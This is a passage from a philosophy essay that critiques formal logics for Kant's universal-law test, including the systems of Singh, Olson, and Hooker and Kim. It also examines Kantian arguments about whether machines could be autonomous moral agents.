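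Singh tried the system on lies and jokes. Both involve knowingly saying something false, but a lie, unlike a joke, achieves its goal only if somebody believes it. Singh added one fact, that if everyone utters a particular falsehood, nobody will believe it. Singh then used Isabelle to prove that lying is prohibited and joking is permissible.

A third proof concerned a famous objection to Kant, who held that you may not lie even to a murderer at your door who asks whether his intended victim is at home. Korsgaard replies that the murderer must be hiding his intentions, so your maxim is really to lie to a liar. Such lies could still work if everyone told them, because the murderer thinks you don't know who he is. Singh's system proved that the lie is permissible.

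Singh also compared three systems on eight tests. One was the base logic with nothing added. Another was based on work from 1976 by Moshe Kroy, who had captured the idea that whatever is permissible for one person is permissible for everyone. The tests asked whether each system:

- adds something to the base logic;
- gives everyone the same obligations;
- rules out contradictory obligations;
- treats a duty to do A and B as equivalent to a duty to do A together with a duty to do B;
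- prohibits acts that not everyone could do;
- represents maxims adequately;
- can prohibit conventional acts;
- can prohibit natural acts.

The base logic passed none of the tests, Kroy's version passed the first two, and Singh's passed all eight. Singh had used the tests as a guide while writing the system, so its perfect score is not surprising. More seriously, none of the eight tests checks whether the system classifies a harmless maxim as permitted.

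With the definitions as printed, no well-formed maxim can pass the universal-law test. A maxim is well-formed only if C → G and C → A(s) are both false at every possible world. A conditional of this kind is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So at every world, the circumstances hold, the goal is unmet and the person does not act. The person therefore never wills the maxim, so there is no world where everyone wills it. The conditional "if everyone wills it, it is not effective" is then automatically true, so the maxim "when a friend is ill, take her soup to cheer her up" is prohibited along with lying.

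Singh's results fit this diagnosis. The proof against lying uses the assumption that the maxim is well-formed, but not the definition of a lie or the fact about trust, so the same steps would prohibit joking. If "permissible" means "not prohibited", Singh's proof that joking is permissible can only be valid because its assumptions cannot all be true. In a comment beside the murderer proof, Singh also acknowledges that the proof does not use the common-sense assumptions.

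The intended condition is that a maxim is well-formed if there is *some* world where the circumstances hold without the goal and *some* world where they hold without the act. Willing and effectiveness should also be judged one world at a time. In any world where the circumstances of the lie hold and everyone wills the maxim, everyone utters the falsehood, nobody believes it, and the goal fails, so the maxim is prohibited. This argument needs the definition of a lie and the fact about trust, and it does not apply to jokes.

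Singh's axiom lets the system infer that an action is prohibited if it fails the test, but not that it is permitted if it passes. To prove that joking is permissible, the system would need a further rule allowing that second inference.

### A false promise in Olson's logic

Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, presents the Formula of the Universal Law Logic, which makes purposes and causes part of the logic. Olson hopes it will lead to more autonomous artificial moral agents, though whether running a universal-law test makes a machine autonomous depends on what autonomy is.

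The logic has four main operators for describing actions:

- Does(a, b): agent a does act b.
- Wills(a, p): agent a wills that p be true.
- Causes(x, p): doing or omitting x causes p to be true.
- For(x, p): the maxim of doing or omitting x in order to bring about p.

Three further operators mark a maxim as permissible, impermissible or obligatory. They apply to an act together with its purpose, so the same act can get different verdicts when done for different purposes. Unlike Singh, Olson leaves circumstances out of the maxim, because people could tailor the circumstances to get the verdict they want.

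Six rules govern the operators:

- **R1.** If x causes p, then if x happens, p is true.
- **R2.** Whoever wills p does not will ¬p.
- **R3.** If p → q, then whoever wills p also wills q.
- **R4.** Willing anything has necessary conditions. The one Olson spells out is being alive.
- **R5.** Whoever acts on the maxim For(x, p) does x and wills p.
- **R6.** If someone acts on For(x, p), then x causes p. The thought is that a rational agent must take her act to be a means to her purpose.

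The universal-law test starts with a set of background facts and adds two assumptions: the agent wills her maxim, and she wills the corresponding universal law. The maxim is permissible if no contradiction follows, and impermissible otherwise.

In Olson's main example, Karli wants money to travel and considers making her friend Jan a false promise to repay it. Let F(a, b) mean that a makes b a false promise of repayment, and T(a) that a has money to travel. Karli's maxim is M = For(F(karli, jan), T(karli)). The universal law, U, is that everyone who wills to have travel money makes somebody a false promise of repayment. Olson supplies three background facts:

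- **B1.** Someone other than Karli also wills to have travel money.
- **B2.** A promise to repay gets its maker travel money only if the other person believes it.
- **B3.** People believe promises to repay only if nobody makes false ones.

The proof then runs as follows.

1. Wills(karli, U) (assumption)
2. Wills(karli, M) (assumption)
3. U → someone makes a false promise (from B1, since U applies to the other person who wants money)
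4. Wills(karli, someone makes a false promise) (from 1, 3 and R3)
5. Wills(karli, nobody believes promises to repay) (from 4, B3 and R3)
6. Wills(karli, promises to repay never get anyone travel money) (from 5, B2 and R3)
7. Wills(karli, ¬Causes(F(karli, jan), T(karli))) (from 6 and R3, since a false promise is a kind of promise)
8. ¬Wills(karli, Causes(F(karli, jan), T(karli))) (from 7 and R2)
9. M → Causes(F(karli, jan), T(karli)) (R6)
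10. Wills(karli, Causes(F(karli, jan), T(karli))) (from 2, 9 and R3)

Lines 8 and 10 contradict each other, so Karli's maxim is impermissible. The proof has no premise that lying is wrong. Olson considers this the main advantage of this approach over systems whose designers have to list moral rules in advance.

### Murder and never helping

Olson's second proof uses Korsgaard's example of a murderous job candidate. Karli plans to murder Jan in order to be hired over her and hold the job securely. The proof takes as background facts that murdering rivals achieves this only if nobody murders you, and that somebody else wants the same job. Under the universal law, that person murders Karli. She therefore wills that murder both is and is not a means to a secure job.

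In the third case, Karli decides never to help anyone so that she has time for leisure. Everyone wants leisure, so under the universal law nobody helps anybody. But nobody can stay alive without some help from others, at least in infancy or illness, so in willing the law Karli wills that she is not alive. By R4, willing anything requires being alive, so in willing her maxim she also wills that she is alive.

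The contradictions are of two kinds. In the false promise and murder cases, Karli wills both that her act brings about her purpose and that it does not. Kantians call this a *contradiction in conception*, and it gives rise to a perfect duty never to do that act for that purpose. When her maxim is never to help others, the universal law conflicts with something she needs in order to will anything. This is a *contradiction in the will*, and it gives rise to an imperfect duty to help sometimes and to some extent.

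Olson's logic can distinguish these by which contradiction appears in the proof. This improves on earlier formalizations, although the sorting is open to dispute. Olson notes that the philosopher Barbara Herman classes murder among the contradictions in the will.

### Is the universal law doing the work?

In the false-promise case, Karli's maxim turns out to be contradictory before anyone universalizes it. Suppose simply that she acts on it.

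1. Karli makes Jan a false promise (R5).
2. The false promise gets her travel money (R6).
3. Jan believes the promise (from 2 and B2).
4. Nobody makes a false promise (from 3 and B3).

Line 4 contradicts line 1. By R3, anyone who wills this maxim wills both that Karli lies and that she doesn't, which R2 rules out. The argument uses neither the universal law nor B1.

The fault lies in B3, under which a single false promise anywhere destroys all trust in promises. This is untrue, since people still lend money even though some borrowers lie. Olson accepts that promising can survive occasional abuse and plans to add expressions such as "most" and "few" to the logic.

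A weaker premise repairs the proof: people believe promises to repay only if *not everyone* who wants money makes false ones. Jan can now believe Karli even though she is lying. But if Karli's maxim works, Jan believes her, so not everyone who wants money is making false promises, and U is false. By willing her maxim, Karli wills that U is false, but she also wills U. This version is much closer to Kant's argument because it depends on Karli making an exception for herself.

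The murder and never-helping proofs do not have this problem, because both need the universal law to reach their contradictions. One murder does not prevent the murderer from keeping the job, and one selfish person can live on the help of others.

### The surgeon's unmet purpose

R3 causes a wider problem. In standard modal logic, the logic of necessity and similar notions, a rule of this kind applies only when logic alone proves the conditional p → q. Olson's proofs also use it with contingent facts, such as someone else wanting money. If that is allowed, a maxim becomes impermissible whenever its purpose is known to be unmet.

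Olson uses a surgeon to show the advantage of judging acts by their purposes. Cutting into a willing patient to save her life should pass the test, although a simple rule against harm would forbid it. Olson does not give a proof. The surgeon's maxim might be, for example, to operate on Jan so that she recovers.

1. If the surgeon acts on the maxim, the operation takes place (R5) and causes Jan's recovery (R6), so Jan has recovered (R1).
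2. So whoever wills the maxim wills that Jan has recovered (R3).
3. Jan has not recovered yet. "If Jan has recovered, then Jan has not recovered" is therefore true, because its first part is false.
4. So the surgeon also wills that Jan has not recovered (from 2, 3 and R3), which contradicts line 2 (R2).

The operation is impermissible, and so is any other attempt to change something. The problem is that if q is a known fact, p → q is true whatever p is. An agent who wills anything therefore wills every known fact, including the ones she is trying to change.

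Known facts can also conflict with the universal law itself. Suppose Sam jogs to get fit, and we know that Bob wants to get fit but doesn't jog. Then the law "everyone who wants to get fit jogs" is false. By R3, if Sam wills the law, he also wills its denial, so it is wrong for him to jog.

Attaching times to statements would help the surgeon, because "Jan is ill on Monday" doesn't conflict with "Jan is well on Friday", but it would not help Sam. Limiting R3 to what logic alone can prove would help both, but it would also block the argument against false promising, which depends on facts about trust.

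A better repair is to let R3 use general causal and social laws but not particular facts, such as Jan's illness or Bob's habits. The repaired proof about false promises still works, since it needs only B2 and the weaker version of B3. The murder proof fails as written because it uses the particular fact that somebody else wants Karli's job. Someone could replace this fact with a general statement that desirable jobs attract rivals, but they would have to decide which facts belong in the imagined world, and the universal-law test includes no rule for deciding that.

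Even then, the surgeon's maxim might not pass. Olson's rule for forming the universal law generalizes over every person named in the purpose. Since the purpose is Jan's recovery, the law is that anyone who wants somebody to recover operates on that person. If Jan's husband and neighbours all operate, the operation is unlikely to work. The obvious remedy is to add the circumstance "when I am a qualified surgeon", but Olson left circumstances out to prevent tailoring.

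### Helping others for leisure

Olson derives a duty to help someone from the case against never helping, but in the notation it is a duty to help someone *for leisure time*. This is because For(x, p) is defined as obligatory when For(¬x, p) is impermissible, which negates the act but keeps the purpose. Since Karli may not adopt a policy of never helping anyone in order to have leisure, the definition implies that she must help someone in order to have leisure.

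This requirement is strange because helping people usually takes up leisure time, and a duty to help others should not depend on whether helping gives the helper leisure. There is also a formal problem, because if helping does not cause leisure, R6 makes the maxim of helping for leisure contradictory and therefore impermissible, so the same maxim is both obligatory and forbidden.

The problem also arises for acts other than helping, such as whistling to bring rain, which is foolish but not wrong. Neither whistling nor refraining from whistling causes rain, so by R6, whistling to bring rain and not whistling to bring rain are both impermissible. By the definition of obligation, both are also obligatory.

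One repair is to run the test twice, first without the universal law and then with it. If the first run produces a contradiction, the program should report that the maxim is a bad plan because it won't work. Only a maxim that passes the first run and fails the second should count as morally impermissible. This resolves the whistler case and would have revealed the problem with B3.

The duty to help also needs a better definition of obligation. The proof shows only that Karli may not adopt the policy of never helping *for the sake of leisure*. To show that she must sometimes help, it would have to rule out never helping, whatever her purpose. The test probably can't do this. Suppose Karli never helps anyone because she wants to finish a matchstick cathedral. Under the universal law, everyone with that ambition stops helping, but hardly anyone has it, so plenty of people are left to help Karli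 and no contradiction follows.

### What a program would still need

Someone could program a repaired version of either system, but the program could not always determine whether a maxim is permissible. It could show that a maxim is impermissible by finding a contradiction. To show that a maxim is permissible in Olson's sense, it would have to establish that no contradiction follows, and no program can do this for every set of formulas in first-order logic, the ordinary logic of "all" and "some" that Olson uses. In small worlds with a fixed number of people and acts, the program could check every possibility. In other cases, it might have to stop searching and treat the maxim as forbidden, as Olson's default rule suggests.

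The program makes the opposite error when it has no information about how promises work. It cannot derive a contradiction from Karli's maxim, so it permits the false promise. Olson claims only that the logic produces moral norms when it has enough background knowledge, which need not include moral rules. By contrast, the designers of the hospital robots described by Bringsjord and colleagues had to supply an ethical code.

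The verdicts still depend heavily on what people put in. With B3 as Olson wrote it, the false promise is contradictory even if only one person makes it. With the weaker version, the result depends on whether the promise is universalized, and without either version, the false promise is allowed. A person also has to decide which facts hold in the imagined world, and both systems start from a maxim that someone has already formulated.

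## Would a machine that reasons coherently about duty be autonomous?

Olson hopes that a logic for the universal-law test will lead to more autonomous machines. *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* goes further. In the version published in 2019, Hooker and Kim argue that a truly autonomous machine would have to be ethical:

1. An action is autonomous if the agent's reasons for it can explain it.
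2. Reasons can explain an action only if they are coherent.
3. Ethical principles are nothing more than necessary conditions for reasons to be coherent.
4. Therefore, autonomous actions cannot be unethical.

Strictly, the first premise should say "if and only if", but their definition of autonomous action supplies the converse, so the argument is valid. Most of the dispute is about premise 3, because the conclusion fails if acting on coherent reasons could ever violate an ethical principle.

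### Autonomy and independence

Hooker and Kim think people fear autonomous machines partly because AI researchers define autonomy badly. A widely cited 1996 definition describes an autonomous agent as a system that acts on its environment "in pursuit of its own agenda". A series of workshops on unmanned vehicles measured autonomy by how little the vehicle needed a human operator, and the definition in a California law on self-driving cars is similar. These definitions all describe independence, but a completely independent caregiver robot could still put its owner's cat in the microwave to make dinner.

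On their view, an autonomous choice also needs a rational basis. A child who answers that 2 + 2 = 5, and boasts that this is his autonomous choice, has misunderstood autonomy. They think a student who says it is ethical to harm the innocent is confused in the same way. But the two cases are not obviously alike. You can show the child his mistake by having him count two baskets of two oranges. To show the student that she has made the same kind of mistake, you would have to find a contradiction in her reasons, and premise 3 implies that there always is one.

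### Two explanations of the same behaviour

Hooker and Kim define an action as behaviour that can be explained both by its causes, such as brain chemistry or electronic circuits, and by the agent's reasons. A mosquito's bite and a hiccup can be explained only by their causes. But someone who holds his breath to stop the hiccups is acting. Neurons cause him to do it, but he also has reasons, since he has heard that it works and finds hiccups annoying. The reasons need not be good, as long as they are his and make enough sense to explain what he did.

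This allows for free action even if everything has a cause. A scanner can detect changes in the brain a few seconds before a person decides to move a finger, but the person may still have a reason for moving it. In *Methods of Ethics*, the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick likewise held that a rational action remains rational even if earlier causes completely determine it.

Machines can meet the same standard. In Hooker's solo 2018 draft of *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, the owner of a household robot asks why it hasn't done the dishes. The robot explains that its joints are starting to rust and that its mechanic has told it to avoid water until it gets a rustproof coating. Hooker thinks that if the owner can routinely have conversations like this with the robot, the owner can rationally regard it as an agent, even if she knows its program well enough to predict everything it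 does.

### The generalization principle

Hooker and Kim get from reasons to ethics by arguing that whether a reason justifies an action cannot depend on who you are. If you think convenience justifies your lie, you must think it justifies the same lie by anyone else who would find it convenient. This leads to the *generalization principle*, which requires you to be able to believe rationally that your reasons for an action are consistent with everyone who has those reasons acting the same way.

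Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, expressed the principle in quantified modal logic. They call C(a) ⇒ A(a) an *action plan*, meaning that agent a takes conditions C as sufficient reason to do A. They also use these symbols:

- P(S): it is physically possible for S to be true.
- ◇S: the agent can rationally believe S.
- □S: rationality requires the agent to believe S.

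Writing ∧ for "and" and ∀x for "for every agent x", they say that a plan is generalizable only if

◇P(C(a) ∧ A(a) ∧ ∀x(C(x) ⇒ A(x))).

The agent can rationally believe it is possible that her reasons apply, that she acts on them, and that everyone has adopted the same plan.

Suppose a shopper steals a watch from an open display because she wants one and can get away with it. If everyone with these reasons stole, the shop would lock up the watches and install security systems, and she could no longer get away with it. One of her reasons would then be false, so her plan fails the test.

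The principle permits some lies. When the Nazi police came looking for Anne Frank's family, office workers in the building where the family was hiding said they had no idea where the family was. They lied to keep the hiding place secret. Even if everyone with this purpose lied and the police stopped believing them, the police would still not know where the family was.

This formula also avoids the problem that the surgeon case raised for Olson's rules, because it doesn't imply that an agent wills every fact she knows. A surgeon can easily believe that if every surgeon had the same plan, people would still need operations and she would still perform them.

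### The ambulance siren

An agent might try to pass the test by adding conditions to her plan. *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* gives the example of a designer who wants a self-driving ambulance to use its siren and lights for non-emergency patients to save time. The general rule fails because if every ambulance followed it, other drivers would ignore the siren and it would no longer save time. So the designer writes a separate rule for each pair of places and each time of day. One rule covers trips from X to Y by route Z between nine and ten in the morning. It applies so rarely that other drivers would behave as before even if everyone adopted it. Each narrow rule therefore passes, although together they make the ambulance behave just as it would under the general rule.

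Hooker and Kim reply that the test applies to the agent's true reason in its full generality, which here is that the siren gets patients there faster. In their 2018 paper, they formally require that if C ⇒ A is someone's action plan, no rule with the same action and narrower conditions is also that person's action plan. Their example is a human ambulance driver who uses his siren because he is late for a meeting with his boss and the traffic is heavy. If he would also use it when late to collect his children from day care, then neither the boss nor the traffic is really part of his reason. His reason is that he needs to be on time and the siren will get him there.

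This is a good reply to the designer, and the same requirement can keep some harmless plans from being rejected. Suppose a woman swims at seven because the pool is quiet then. If everyone who likes a quiet pool came at seven, it would be packed, so her plan fails. But perhaps her real plan is to come whenever the pool is quietest. If everyone did that, they would spread out over the day, and she could probably still have a quiet swim. The verdict depends on which description of her plan is true. The formula can't determine that, and in 2018 Hooker and Kim left the job to humans.

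If a neural network controls the siren, the plan becomes something like "use the siren when this network outputs 'siren on'". The designer must then work out what would happen if the same network controlled every ambulance, which is hard when nobody can see why the network produces the outputs it does.

Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, propose a hybrid system in which an ethical principle produces a *test proposition* and observation determines whether it is true. In the siren case, the proposition is that the designer can rationally believe sirens would still save time if all ambulances used them on every trip. Machine learning could help predict how drivers would react, but it would supply only facts. Kim and colleagues do not want machines to learn values from human behaviour, because what people do does not show what they ought to do. They give the example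 of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that repeated the racist remarks people sent it on Twitter.

### Respecting other agents' plans

A second principle forbids an agent from choosing a plan if she is rationally bound to believe that it interferes with another agent's plan. Hooker and Kim argue that if you override someone for certain reasons, you must accept that they could override you for the same reasons. You would then be deciding not to do what you have decided to do, which is a contradiction.

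In the 2018 notation, if b's plan is D(b) ⇒ B(b), then a's plan violates b's autonomy when

□P(C(a) ∧ D(b)) ∧ □(A(a) ↪ ¬B(b)).

The hooked arrow means that *a*'s act interferes with *b*'s. So *a* must be bound to believe both that the two sets of reasons could apply together and that her act would interfere with his. For example, you plan to cross the road to catch a bus if no cars are coming. Someone who pulls you back when the road is clear violates your autonomy, but someone who pulls you out of the path of a car you haven't noticed does not, because you planned to cross only if there were no cars.

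Hooker and Kim apply this to a nursing home patient who refuses her medication and doesn't want a robot to tell the staff. Machine ethics pioneers Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson had built a system that scores each option on each duty. Telling the staff scores +1 for doing good and −2 for autonomy, while keeping quiet scores −1 and +2, so the robot keeps quiet. Hooker and Kim object that the patient's wish for secrecy is only a wish, and that telling the staff does not interfere with any plan of hers. The case would be different if the staff then confined her to the building when she planned to go out, unless she had given informed consent to this policy.

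They also think that scores are the wrong way to represent autonomy. Suppose a company benefits 10,000 stockholders by getting an innocent manager sent to prison. To forbid this, the system would have to score the violation of her autonomy at −10,001. If there were only one stockholder, −2 would be enough, even though the company does the same thing to her in both cases.

In *AI, alignment, and the categorical imperative*, McDonald (2022) argues that the autonomy principle forbids too much. Two guests at a party both want the last slice of brie. Whoever reaches it first thwarts the other's plan but does nothing wrong. Hooker and Kim could reply that a reasonable guest plans to take the slice only if she gets there first, and this condition can't be true of both guests.

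The principle also permits too much. Kim and colleagues discuss a driver who sees a pedestrian dash in front of her car while another car follows close behind. She will hit the pedestrian unless she brakes, but if she brakes, the car behind may crash into hers. They conclude that she must brake, because she can rationally believe it possible that the other driver will be unharmed, "even if this is improbable". An act that will very probably kill someone can therefore pass, as long as it is not certain to. Their third principle, maximizing expected utility, applies only to options that pass the first two tests, and only braking does, so she would have to brake even if the vehicle behind were a bus full of children.

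### Reasons from a neural network

In the 2018 and 2021 papers, the agent is the human who writes the machine's rules. To be autonomous itself, a machine would have to form its own action plans and give a coherent reason for each. It would also have to find the general plan behind its specific ones and test that plan against the ethical principles, but it would not need feelings or sympathy. An autonomous ambulance, for instance, would need to work out whether drivers would ignore sirens if every ambulance misused them.

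Hooker and Kim called this "an extremely daunting challenge" and thought machines might manage it only in limited areas such as driving or household chores. In 2022, McDonald doubted that AI systems could imagine a world where everyone acts on the same plan. That doubt looks much weaker today because language models can readily describe what would happen if every ambulance misused its siren.

Hooker and Kim write in a note to their 2019 paper that the output of a robot's neural network is a cause of its behaviour, not a reason for it. They give the example of a man who avoids a bridge where he once had an accident. If the memory just makes him turn away, it is only a cause. If he avoids the bridge because driving over it makes him nervous and he dislikes being nervous, he has a reason, even if the bridge is safe. Likewise, a network that outputs only "siren on" causes the robot's behaviour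 without giving it a reason.

A language model could also output a reason that someone can test for coherence, such as "I left the siren off because the patient is stable, and drivers stop pulling over if they hear sirens too often." Hooker and Kim can't object that this reason comes from a neural network, since on their theory every action has physical causes and a person's reasons come from a brain. Hooker had suggested training a network to produce reasons for its output and then testing them. He thought engineers could choose a machine's reasons in advance without compromising its autonomy, because nature and society likewise determine ours. Kim and colleagues, however, require the part of a system that makes ethical decisions to consist of explicit rules.

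By the standard Hooker applied to the household robot, a language model that drives an ambulance and discusses its decisions sensibly would seem to be an agent, at least if the reasons it states are the ones it acts on. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) rejects this kind of inference. It argues that a recording played in court can produce the same words as a witness, but only the witness is governed by the norms those words express. The comparison is not quite fair, because a language model, unlike a recording, can answer new questions. The paper's better argument is that models stop resembling agents in unfamiliar situations, under adversarial pressure and when their objectives conflict.

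Treating the model as an agent would also create obligations toward it. Hooker holds that if we choose to treat machines as agents, we must respect their autonomy, so the owner of an autonomous household robot could not throw it away just because she wanted a new one. He doubts that machines have the sort of welfare we would be obliged to promote. On his view, then, a machine that feels nothing could still be a moral patient because it is an agent. This rules out the possibility, raised by Semler, of a moral agent that nobody can wrong.

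### Can anyone be blamed?

Suppose the ambulance uses its siren just to get back to base sooner. If Hooker and Kim are right, this is not an action, and neither is the shopper's theft. But we don't blame people for hiccups, which aren't actions either, so it is hard to see how we could blame the shopper.

Sidgwick raised a related problem in *The Kantian Conception of Free Will* (1888), arguing that Kant uses "freedom" in two senses without noticing. In the first, which Sidgwick calls Good or Rational Freedom, people are free to the extent that they act rationally. Kant relies on this sense when he calls freedom a "causality according to immutable laws", which Sidgwick takes to mean that the will actually follows those laws to the extent that it is free. In the second, Neutral or Moral Freedom, people are just as free when they choose wrong as when they choose right. Kant needs this sense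 to explain how a thief was free when he stole and so deserves blame.

Sidgwick thought that Kantians could not fix this problem by changing a word. If they keep only Rational Freedom, they lose Kant's account of responsibility. If they keep only Neutral Freedom, they lose the inspiring idea that people realize their true selves by obeying the moral law, because a scoundrel's life expresses his free choice as much as a saint's does.

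Hooker and Kim's argument uses Rational Freedom, and Hooker accepts the consequence. He thinks ethics does better without the idea of responsibility, and calls the question of whether to blame the machine or its designer a "nonproblem". He would have us encourage good behaviour instead, by educating people, punishing them when it helps, repairing faulty machines, and making manufacturers pay for harm even if they took every precaution. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) also places the burden on humans, but it keeps the idea of responsibility and assigns it to the people and organizations that develop and use the system. Hooker's proposal may be sensible policy, but it doesn't explain how a machine could be a responsible moral agent, since he does without responsibility for humans too.

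Constitutivists, who hold that the norms of rationality and morality follow from what it is to be an agent, have a better reply. Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, allows that imperfect and even "massively defective" agents are still agents, and that others can still reason with them. A student whose proof fails hasn't proved anything, but she was trying to, so her teacher can mark the attempt wrong. Similarly, the shopper was able to act on coherent reasons and failed to, so we can blame her.

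Defining an agent as anything with the *capacity* for autonomous action allows for blame and for the view that an agent must be able to break the moral law, but it weakens the conclusion about machines. An agent can fail to use that capacity, so building an autonomous machine does not guarantee ethical behaviour. Hooker seems to accept this when he compares building such machines to raising children, warns that some will become "clever scoundrels", and recommends safeguards.

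### Why should a machine care about being an agent?

In 2006 the philosopher David Enoch raised a different problem for constitutivism. He imagined a *shmagent*, a being very similar to an agent but lacking whatever aim makes something an agent. If you tell the shmagent that it isn't really acting, it replies that it is happy not to act. Enoch compared agency to chess. The rules of chess determine which moves are correct, but they matter to you only if you have a reason to play. Similarly, the standards of agency would matter only to someone who had a reason to be an agent, and those standards can't supply that reason. If Hooker and Kim told a machine that its incoherent reasons meant it was not an agent, it could likewise ask why it should care about being one.

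Ferrero answers that agency, unlike chess, is inescapable. All other activities, including chess, are exercises of agency. You can stop playing chess to ask whether it is worth playing, but you can't stop being an agent to ask whether agency is worthwhile, because asking for reasons is something agents do. Something indifferent to reasons might produce the shmagent's speech, but it would pose no more of a challenge than a parrot repeating the same words.

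Silverstein (2015), in *The Shmagency Question*, also defends constitutivism but denies that agency is inescapable, since people escape it whenever they fall asleep. He argues that an agent can sensibly ask whether to remain one, for example when deciding whether to take a nap or throw himself on a grenade to save his comrades. The standards of agency determine the answer, which is sometimes to stop. A being that isn't an agent, such as a squirrel, has no reason to become one, because only beings that can act for reasons have reasons to do anything.

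Silverstein's reply seems the better of the two, but it may not help Hooker and Kim. He argues that a being without the essential features of agency would not be much like an agent, and would at best resemble an animal driven by its desires. This is plausible if the being can't act for reasons at all. But Hooker and Kim also hold that behaviour isn't action if the reasons for it fail an ethical test. A machine could make long-term plans, correct its beliefs and explain its choices, but make an exception for itself whenever this is useful. It would look much more like a clever, selfish person than an animal driven by its desires, and it seems able to ask why it should stop. To use Silverstein's reply, Hooker and Kim would have to show that this machine doesn't really act for reasons.

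Even if they could show this, the machine might carry on as before. Both replies concern what agents have reason to do, and neither would restrain something that isn't an agent. Hooker and Kim would probably agree, since they want engineers to ensure that independent machines are also truly autonomous.

### A consistent fanatic

Suppose a robot burns every book it considers blasphemous. It would burn its own copies too, and thinks others should stop it if it ever tried to protect such a book. Its plan is generalizable, because burning would still destroy these books if everyone did it. McDonald recalls Hegel's complaint that Kant's universal law is an "empty formalism", and the robot is a good example of this problem.

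Hooker and Kim would presumably say that the robot interferes with a librarian's plan to keep the books. Their argument for the autonomy principle was that anyone who overrides others must accept being overridden for the same reasons. The robot does accept this, because it thinks others should override it if it ever protects a blasphemous book, and that view is consistent with burning one now.

The logic doesn't settle the matter either. Under the 2021 definition, two plans conflict if the reasons for both could apply but both acts could not happen, so the librarian and the robot interfere with each other equally. The hooked arrow in the 2018 version can point in only one direction, but Hooker and Kim do not analyse interference any further. Someone therefore has to decide who is interfering with whom before applying the formula. The utilitarian principle doesn't necessarily favour the librarian,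 because Hooker and Kim define utility as whatever the agent regards as an end in itself, and for the robot that could be a world without blasphemy.

The best constitutivist reply is probably that any agent who acts on its own conclusions must value its power to reach them and, since reasons are universal, must also value the same power in others, including the librarian. But the robot might value its power to choose only as a means of getting rid of blasphemy. It might also agree that the librarian's choices give *her* reasons to act but deny that they give the robot any. Ferrero and Silverstein do not answer these objections in their replies to Enoch. Ferrero leaves aside whether agency can yield substantive norms, and Silverstein treats the worry that agency is too thin to yield them as a separate objection.

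Coherence may therefore be enough to rule out the watch thief and the designer of the ambulance, whose plans work only if most other people don't do the same, but not the book burner, who would be glad if everyone joined in.

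## What do Kantians say such a machine lacks?

Even if engineers ruled out the book burner's plan and built a machine that always passed Kant's test, many Kantians would deny that it was a moral agent, because they think it would have no will. They disagree about why. Some say its principles would belong to its designers. Others say that it could never be tempted, that it could not feel respect for the moral law, or that there would be no "I" in it to will anything.

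### Whose law is it?

Kant argues in his *Critique of Practical Reason* that if God caused everything people did, they would be no freer than the mechanical figures Jacques de Vaucanson built in the eighteenth century, such as his flute player. Such people might think, and might even believe that they acted spontaneously, but that belief would be false, because the first cause of their movements would lie in someone else's power.

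Fedotova (2023) argues in *The Problem of the Possibility of an Artificial Moral Agent* that what looks like a machine's will is the will of the people who developed it, and that its goals are the ones they want it to serve. If it does something they did not expect, Fedotova counts this as an error for somebody to correct, not as evidence that the machine has its own will.

In *Kantian Moral Agency and the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Manna and Nath (2021) add that a programmed machine can follow only hypothetical imperatives, which apply only if someone has a certain goal. Programmers choose a machine's rules because they expect the results to please its users, so the users' happiness determines what the machine does. Manna and Nath think this would be true even if someone programmed in the categorical imperative.

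That argument confuses the reason for installing a rule with the rule's content. A shopkeeper may program a robot assistant never to lie because honest service brings in customers. The robot's rule is still "never lie", not "never lie if you want customers". Similarly, a father might teach his daughter to be honest so that people will like her, and she might grow up to think lying is wrong whether or not anyone likes her.

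The example of the daughter is also a problem for Fedotova because, as Sullins said in reply to Bringsjord, education shapes people's goals too. Fedotova considers the Kantian philosopher Barbara Herman's view that people need moral training before they can use the universal-law test, because they must first notice that a situation raises a moral question. Fedotova worries that a will shaped by training would not be autonomous, and holds that moral awareness has to come from within. Taken strictly, this would mean that nobody with a normal upbringing is autonomous.

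Anyone who presses the objection therefore has to say how programming differs from upbringing. Programmers have purposes of their own, but so do parents, so this alone can't be the difference. In *Kant and Artificial Intelligence* (Kim and Schönecker, eds., 2022), Lisa Benossi and Sven Bernecker rely on an account of autonomy that suggests a better answer. On this account, people are autonomous because they make the moral law binding on themselves, even though they don't invent it.

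Where a principle came from then matters less than why it binds someone now. If the father telephoned to say that lying was fine, his daughter would not start lying. By contrast, a code governs the hospital robot R1, which Bringsjord and colleagues described, only as long as the hospital keeps that code installed.

Someone could change the daughter's principles too, for example by brainwashing her, but that doesn't show that the principles she has now aren't hers. So the fact that engineers can always correct a machine doesn't settle whether its principles are its own. If a machine had learned its principles, could give one up for a good reason, and didn't give one up just because its developers told it to, it would be much more like the daughter than like R1.

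Benossi and Bernecker would not accept this. They say that a moral law a robot had learned would ultimately come from an "alien hand", just as a hard-wired one would. But on their own account, autonomy depends on whether the robot can make the law binding on itself, not on where the law came from. They deny that a robot can do this mainly because, they say, robots follow rules blindly. This is true of R1, but they would need to argue that it is also true of a machine that can question its rules.

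Dieter Schönecker, in the same collection, gives a shorter argument that applies to every computer. He argues that duty presupposes freedom from natural causes, but the laws of physics determine what computers do, so they are not free and cannot have practical reason. Adding quantum randomness would not make them free, because a free act is not a matter of chance.

But physics governs brains as well. Kant's solution was that a person is determined as part of the world we experience, but free as a *thing in itself*, which we cannot experience. If he was right, we cannot find out whether a person or a machine is free by examining the brain or the circuits. Kant thought we know that we are free only because we are conscious of the moral law. The argument therefore can't exclude machines until someone shows that they lack this consciousness.

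### Temptation and the holy will

In 2009 the philosopher Ryan Tonkens argued that a Kantian moral agent must be able to break the moral law, because part of the achievement of doing your duty is that you could have done otherwise. Chakraborty and Bhuyan (2023), in *Can artificial intelligence be a Kantian moral agent?*, quote this with approval and describe moral reasoning as a struggle, or "dialectic", between inclination and law. For example, a nurse at the end of a long shift wants to go home but stays because she promised a patient she would. A machine has no such wants to overcome. Powers had counted this in the machine's favour, since it would never suffer from weakness of will.

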